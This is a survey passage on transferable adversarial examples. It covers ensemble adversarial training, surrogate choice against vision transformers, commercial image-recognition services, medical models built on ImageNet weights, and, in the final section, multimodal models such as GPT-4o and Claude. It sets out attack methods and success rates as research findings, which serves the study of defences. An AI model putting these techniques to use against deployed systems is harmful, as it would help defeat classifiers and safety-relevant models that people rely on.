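Fixed surrogates can also supply adversarial examples for training a defence. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) developed this method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* after finding a flaw in the Inception-v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. Kurakin and colleagues had generated the adversarial examples for that training on the network itself, using a one-step attack towards the least likely label.

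A network can lower its loss on such examples by becoming more robust, or by curving its loss surface near the training images so that the one-step attack follows a misleading gradient. The tests suggested the second explanation. With a budget of 16, the one-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6% on the adversarially trained Inception-v3, but the same attack computed on an ordinary Inception-v4 caused 36.3%. A transferred attack should not normally beat a white-box one. When Tramèr and colleagues moved the image by half the budget in a random direction before taking the gradient step, the white-box error rate rose to 64.8%.

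To remedy this, they took some of the adversarial training examples from networks whose weights no longer changed. For each batch, they chose at random between the network in training and the fixed networks, computed one-step adversarial examples on the chosen network, and replaced half of the images with them. The network in training could not weaken examples that came from another network.

They trained three networks this way. The first was an Inception-v3 trained with examples from fixed copies of Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. The second was also an Inception-v3, with Inception-ResNet-v2 added as a third source. The third was an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained with examples from fixed copies of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. None of them used examples from a VGG network. Dong and colleagues' tests and many later ones used these three networks as their adversarially trained Inception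 targets.

The table shows top-1 error rates in percent. The transfer column shows the highest rate among 20 attacks from networks not used in the training.

| Network | Training | No attack | White-box, one step | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Adversarial, own examples | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception-v3 | Two fixed sources | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
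| Inception-v3 | Three fixed sources | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarial, own examples | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Two fixed sources | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Adding two fixed source models to training lowered Inception-v3's worst transfer error by 6.8 points. Adding a third lowered it by only 0.6 and made the network much weaker against the white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from decoupling the adversarial examples from the network being trained, and only slightly from the diversity of the examples. Attacks crafted on an ensemble of the three networks not used in training were no stronger than attacks crafted on each one alone.

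The method did not protect against stronger white-box attacks. Iterated attacks and the attack with a random first step caused error rates similar to those on the earlier adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists the same weakness. But a random first step made attacks transfer less well, so the attack that used it posed little threat when the attacker did not have the network's weights.

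The Inception-ResNet-v2 finished first among 70 defences in the first round of the NIPS 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights, and most of the final entries built on it. One, which randomly altered images before passing them to the network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted. The overall winner, a defence based on image denoising, had only 11.8% accuracy against one of those attacks.

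Tramèr and colleagues also derived a theoretical guarantee, but it covers only future attacks that are not much stronger on average than those used in training. Later attacks were much stronger. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) introduced an attack designed to defeat defences that resist transferred examples. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Niu and colleagues' 2025 results for GGS imply an average success rate of at least about 71% on the three defended networks, compared with about 21% at best for Dong and colleagues' momentum attack on a single surrogate.

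## Transfer to vision transformers and deployed systems

Most of the comparisons so far tested VGG and Inception surrogates against other convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A real target may be a vision transformer, a commercial service with unknown training data, or a public network adapted to another task. The ranking of surrogates can change with each of these targets.

### How a vision transformer processes an image

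A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224×224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 768 numbers each. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds another learned vector that encodes the patch's position. Each layer then updates the vectors by self-attention:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

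The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three linear maps of the patch vectors, and $d$ is the length of a row of $Q$. The softmax gives each patch a set of weights that determine how much it takes from every patch. Opposite corners of the image can therefore interact in the first layer, whereas a 3×3 filter in VGG's first layer covers only neighbouring pixels.

Some later transformers are closer to convolutional networks. Swin limits attention to local windows, PiT shrinks the grid between stages, and Visformer uses convolutions in its early layers.

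### Transfer in both directions

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) measured transfer between transformers and residual networks, but did not test VGG or Inception. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, and kept the highest of the three transfer rates. The table gives their ImageNet transfer rates in percent, with a perturbation budget of about 16 levels. BiT-50x1 is a residual network pretrained on a larger image collection.

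| Surrogate | ViT-B | ViT-L | BiT-50x1 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 89.4 | – |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the surrogates and targets in this table, but the caption and the examples in the text agree with the reading here.)

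Adversarial examples transferred far better between two transformers or two ordinary residual networks than from one type to the other. Examples made on ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 almost twice as often as examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B. White-box PGD reduced ViT-B's accuracy to zero, so transformers are not generally resistant to attack.

On shared targets, ResNet-50 was the better surrogate against BiT-50x1 (55.3% to 40.8%), while ViT-B was slightly better against a larger BiT network (27.4% to 24.4%). These results do not show that ViT-B is the better surrogate overall, but both targets are residual networks, which may favour ResNet-50.

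The difference between convolution and attention only partly explains how well adversarial examples transfer. Examples from BiT-50x1 fooled ResNet-50 less often than examples from ViT-B did, although BiT-50x1 and ResNet-50 are both residual networks. Input size also mattered. Examples from a ViT-L with 224-pixel input fooled a ViT-L with 512-pixel input on 64.5% of images, while examples from the 512-pixel model fooled the 224-pixel model on 43.4%.

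Mahmood and colleagues also tried to use the low transfer as a defence, by choosing at random between a transformer and a BiT network for each image. An attacker with access to both networks could combine their gradients and fool this defence on 91.8% of ImageNet images. The defence worked better when the attacker had to train a surrogate on the target's labels, keeping 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 26 points more than a single network. A transformer was the strongest surrogate in that test, ahead of the convolutional networks.

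### VGG-16 against four transformers

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) tests VGG-16 directly against transformers, with two residual networks for comparison. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, a nominal budget of 16 levels and eight attacks. P2FA, BFA, MFAA and ILPD work on the surrogate's internal features, while ANDA and GI-FGSM modify the gradient steps. DiffAttack uses an image-generating diffusion model, and LTA is the paper's own method. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent, and the averages cover ViT-B, PiT, Visformer and Swin.

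| Attack | VGG-16, average | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-152, average | VGG-16 on ViT-B | ResNet-50 on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 46.0 | 68.1 | 80.9 | 15.2 | 39.4 |
| BFA | 61.7 | 72.8 | 82.5 | 30.4 | 49.5 |
| MFAA | 43.6 | 45.5 | 59.9 | 22.0 | 24.0 |
| ANDA | 50.2 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 24.7 | 42.4 |
| GI-FGSM | 36.7 | 29.6 | 44.6 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| ILPD | 63.8 | 61.0 | 67.6 | 32.9 | 46.1 |
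| DiffAttack | 54.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 38.8 | 29.4 |
| LTA | 97.2 | 86.5 | 91.7 | 93.7 | 71.3 |

VGG-16 has a higher average than ResNet-50 with four of the eight attacks, but a higher average than ResNet-152 with only two. Its weakest results are on ViT-B. With ILPD, VGG-16 scores about 13 points higher than ResNet-50 on both Visformer and Swin, but 13 points lower on ViT-B. VGG-16 may do better against transformers that process images partly locally, as convolutional networks do. Such transformers also seem to be easier targets in general, since Wang and colleagues' four-network ensemble fooled Swin about twice as often as ViT.

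VGG-16's best result comes from LTA. This attack encodes the image with part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and changes the encoded version $z$ instead of the pixels. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[J(t(\mathrm{Dec}(z)), y)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\, |x'_i - x_i| - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Dec}$ turns the code back into an image $x'$ with $n$ pixel values, $t$ is a random resize and crop, and $\lambda$ is 10. Decoded changes are mostly smooth, and Shaar and colleagues argue that smooth changes affect features that convolutional networks and transformers share. They suggest VGG-16 does so well here because of its "simpler, more generic feature representations", an explanation similar to the one Su and colleagues gave in 2018.

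However, LTA penalises changes beyond the 16-level limit but does not prevent them. On the 0 to 1 pixel scale, exceeding the limit by an average of 8 levels adds only 0.31 to the objective. A fall in the surrogate's probability for the correct label from 0.50 to 0.36 is enough to offset this. LTA may therefore make larger changes to the image when the surrogate's loss rises more easily, which could partly explain VGG-16's lead with LTA.

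### Inception-v3 and transformers

Transfer between Inception-v3 and vision transformers is uneven in the same way as for the residual networks. In tests in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), every attack had a much lower success rate from Inception-v3 to ViT-B than from ViT-B to Inception-v3. The paper suggests that the two designs extract information from images differently.

Better attacks can improve transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) modifies the surrogate's forward pass. With ViT-B as the surrogate, this raised the average success rate on six convolutional networks from 50.9% with an ordinary momentum attack to 84.3%.

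For targeted attacks, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, tested VGG-16 and Inception-v3 as surrogates against the same transformer. The table gives the percentage of images that Swin assigned to the chosen label after 200 steps, with a budget of 16. CFM mixes in features from other images during the attack. The block method, which the paper introduces, can be added to either attack. It divides the image into 16 blocks and, at each step, pushes nine of them separately, as well as the whole image, toward the chosen class.

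| Surrogate | Logit loss | Logit loss with blocks | CFM | CFM with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 28.8 | 41.5 | 54.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.5 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 43.4 |
| VGG-16 (BN) | 6.5 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 11.4 |

The order is the same in all four columns and matches the order on convolutional targets in *Logit Margin Matters*, so the laboratory ranking for targeted attacks held on this transformer. But the gap between VGG-16 and Inception-v3 depended on the target. With CFM and the block method, Inception-v3 was about a point ahead of VGG-16 on DenseNet-121 but more than nine points behind on Swin.

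Zeng and colleagues explain failed targeted transfer by differences in the image regions that networks use to recognize the chosen class. When they attacked VGG-16, the regions that contributed most to that class in VGG-16 covered 38% of the corresponding regions in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, but only 25% of those in Inception-v3. The block method raised these figures to about 64% and 50%. It also processes ten images per step instead of one, so some of its gain may come from the extra computation.

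Recent tests do not always use VGG or Inception networks as surrogates. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) uses three residual-type networks and DenseNet-121 as its convolutional surrogates. *RaPA* (2025) still uses Inception-v3, alongside ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a ViT. Its targeted attack had an average success rate of 45.0% from ResNet-50 to transformers and 51.2% from the ViT to convolutional networks. The sets of targets differ, but these rates are much closer together than the untargeted rates Mahmood and colleagues found in the two directions.

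### Four commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested transfer to image-recognition services from Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu and Google. The two tasks were recognising objects and classifying faces as male or female. They combined surrogates, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings. For each task, they applied every setting to the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was about 26 pixel levels, which left faint visible noise in some images.

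Success is harder to define for a service than for an ImageNet classifier, because a service returns several labels with confidence scores, drawn from a much larger vocabulary. The researchers listed the acceptable labels for each object class and ignored any returned label with low confidence. Their misclassification rate is the share of submitted images for which no acceptable label remained. Their matching rate is the share for which a remaining label matched the surrogate's wrong prediction. An image can count towards both rates or only one, because a service may return the right and the wrong label together.

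With residual surrogates, the misclassification rate for objects averaged 14% and ranged from 6% to 23% across the four services. The matching rate averaged about 7%. The misclassification rates include any photographs that a service would have labelled wrongly without an attack.

In a regression on the object results, the service and the attack algorithm accounted for about 89% of the variation in misclassification. The surrogate's pretraining, data augmentation and adversarial training together added about one percentage point, and the depth of the residual network added almost nothing. FGSM and another one-step attack caused the highest misclassification rates.

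Mao and colleagues compared VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-18 as surrogates and found that none was dominant. This contradicts Su and colleagues' finding that VGG transfers best, but the comparison uses only a small part of the experiment. Residual networks account for 162 of the 180 settings (three depths, with and without pretraining, three versions of the training data and nine attacks). VGG-16 and Inception-v3 account for the other 18, with one setting per attack for each network. Mao and colleagues left architecture out of the main regressions because testing it in every combination would have taken too many resources, and they based their conclusion on a chart of average rates for each attack.

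A separate test did find a difference within the VGG family. As a surrogate, VGG-16 produced a misclassification rate 7.8 points higher than VGG-11 did (p < 0.001), while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were level with VGG-11. Mao and colleagues conclude that a moderate depth is best. They found a similar pattern when residual networks attacked a local VGG-16, with ResNet-34 doing better than both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. However, the VGG test used only one set of weights for each depth, so it shows only that this particular VGG-16 was a better surrogate than the other three networks. Attributing the difference to depth would require a second trained copy of each.

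The regressions also allow a rough comparison between families. Adding up the coefficients gives an average misclassification rate of about 22% for VGG-16, 14% for the other three VGG networks, and 13% for a ResNet-18 with the same kind of training. This suggests that VGG-16 kept some advantage over ResNet-18 on these services. It does not necessarily conflict with the finding that no architecture dominated, because VGG-16 could have a higher average without leading in every attack or in the matching rate. The regressions do not give a comparable figure for Inception-v3.

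Mao and colleagues also randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by the full budget, making up to 1,000 attempts to fool the surrogate. The resulting images had an average misclassification rate of 29% on the services, higher than many of the gradient-based attacks. Images that random noise can push across a surrogate's boundary are probably easy to misclassify, which would raise this rate. Even so, the rates in the main tests are harder to interpret, because some of the errors may come from general image damage instead of directions that the surrogate and target share. The size of the change, measured by Euclidean distance, had a correlation of more than 0.8 with misclassification.

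### The objection about ten classes

Su and colleagues used networks that recognise 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the object surrogates of Mao and colleagues recognised only ten. The surrogates' dataset had roughly 500 images per class, 80% of which were used for training. Such a small training set could hide an advantage that VGG has when it learns from the full collection. Having fewer classes also changes the attack. A 1,000-class network may mistake one dog breed for another after a small change to the image, but a ten-class network may have no similar class, so the loss gradient can point in a different direction.

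The objection is strongest for surrogates without pretraining, which learned everything from about 4,000 images, and weaker for pretrained ones. For the object task, Mao and colleagues froze the pretrained surrogates' ImageNet weights in every layer but the last, so the attacks still used features learned from the full collection. If limited training were the main problem, pretraining should have improved transfer considerably. On the residual surrogates, it instead lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. In the face task, where they retrained all layers, pretraining raised the error rates by one to two points.

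These results make it unlikely that limited training data alone explains the disagreement with Su and colleagues, but pretraining might affect VGG differently. The difference in the number of labels could also contribute. A direct test would attack the same services with the same photographs, using ten-class and 1,000-class versions of VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-18 as surrogates. Without that test, the study is better evidence that VGG's lead is not guaranteed on deployed systems than that the lead has disappeared.

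### Targets that share public weights

A company or hospital may start from public ImageNet weights and train the network further on its own images. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested how this pretraining affects the transfer of adversarial examples in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 to detect diabetic eye disease, abnormalities in chest X-rays, and cancer in lymph-node tissue, starting some networks from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. The perturbations were small, about 2.5 pixel levels.

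They measured the target's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which for two classes is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. The table averages results over the two architectures and two attacks, FGSM and PGD. Lower values mean better transfer.

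| Architectures | Target's start | Surrogate's start | Eye | X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
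| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Pretraining both networks greatly increased transfer for eye images. When the surrogate and target had different architectures, the target's AUC fell to 0.24 if both were pretrained on ImageNet, but only to 0.86 if the surrogate started from random weights. The pretrained target was the same in both cases, so its weakness cannot explain the difference. Random noise is not the cause either, because perturbations whose values were shuffled into new positions barely changed the AUC in a test with randomly initialized networks.

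The effect was smaller for X-rays and reversed for tissue. It was larger where pretraining helped more on ordinary images, and this benefit was 0.08 for eye images, 0.03 for X-rays and zero for tissue. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks keep more of their ImageNet features when these are useful for the new task, which makes the networks more alike. Identical starting weights may also contribute when both networks share an architecture, but they cannot explain the increased transfer between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The link to the benefit of pretraining is tentative because it rests on only three tasks.

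Shared pretraining helped attacks transfer even when the surrogate and target learned from different medical images. In a further test, the surrogate could draw on a separate half of the data, and each target trained on a tenth as many images. On eye images, with different surrogate and target architectures, attacks reduced a pretrained target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.45, but a randomly initialized target's only from 0.61 to 0.60. In the tissue task, pretraining also slightly increased transfer in this test, whereas it had reduced transfer with more training data.

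These results give some support to Petrov and Hospedales's argument that public networks are good surrogates for systems built from them. They also show that shared pretraining can matter more than shared architecture. For eye images, adversarial examples transferred better between two different architectures with shared pretraining than between two copies of one architecture without it. For X-rays the two effects were about equal, and for tissue images shared architecture mattered much more.

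The standard VGG and Inception weights were both trained on ImageNet, so either surrogate would share pretraining data with a target adapted from a public ImageNet network. A surrogate with the same architecture as the target would usually share its starting weights too. An attacker facing an adapted Inception-v3 might therefore do better with Inception-v3 than with VGG-16, even though VGG-16 transfers better in most laboratory comparisons. Bortsova and colleagues did not test VGG, and they found no consistent difference in vulnerability between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121.

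### Surrogates for multimodal models

Multimodal models accept images and text together. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which a language model processes with the user's text. Many open models use the encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. An attacker can therefore use CLIP or an open multimodal model as a surrogate that may have the same encoder as the target, or at least one trained in a similar way.

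*MMDT* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal models, computes adversarial images on the open models LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP, and reports that transfer to hidden models varies with the surrogate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP as the surrogate and tests on targets including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commercial models that newer ones have since replaced.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) compares several surrogates, and combinations of them, for attacks on GPT-4o. Qwen-VL alone gave a success rate of 13% and LLaVA alone gave 16%, while the two together reached 41%. Adding MiniGPT-4 and then InternVL raised this only to 45%. The paper presents these rounded figures as descriptive, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

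The same paper tested the attack on separate image encoders. The attack succeeded on 82% of images with the reference CLIP encoder, 52% with EVA-CLIP, and 39% to 45% with two encoders from outside the CLIP family. Similarity between surrogate and target therefore still matters, but it now includes training on captioned images as well as architecture.

None of the surrogates named in these three papers is a VGG or Inception network. Other surrogates have become common for multimodal targets, though three papers are too few to show that researchers no longer use VGG and Inception there. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses VGG-16 as a target. In one of its comparisons, every transfer attack succeeded on VGG-16, but only the paper's own method also succeeded on every commercial service tested, so success on VGG-16 was a poor predictor of success on those services.
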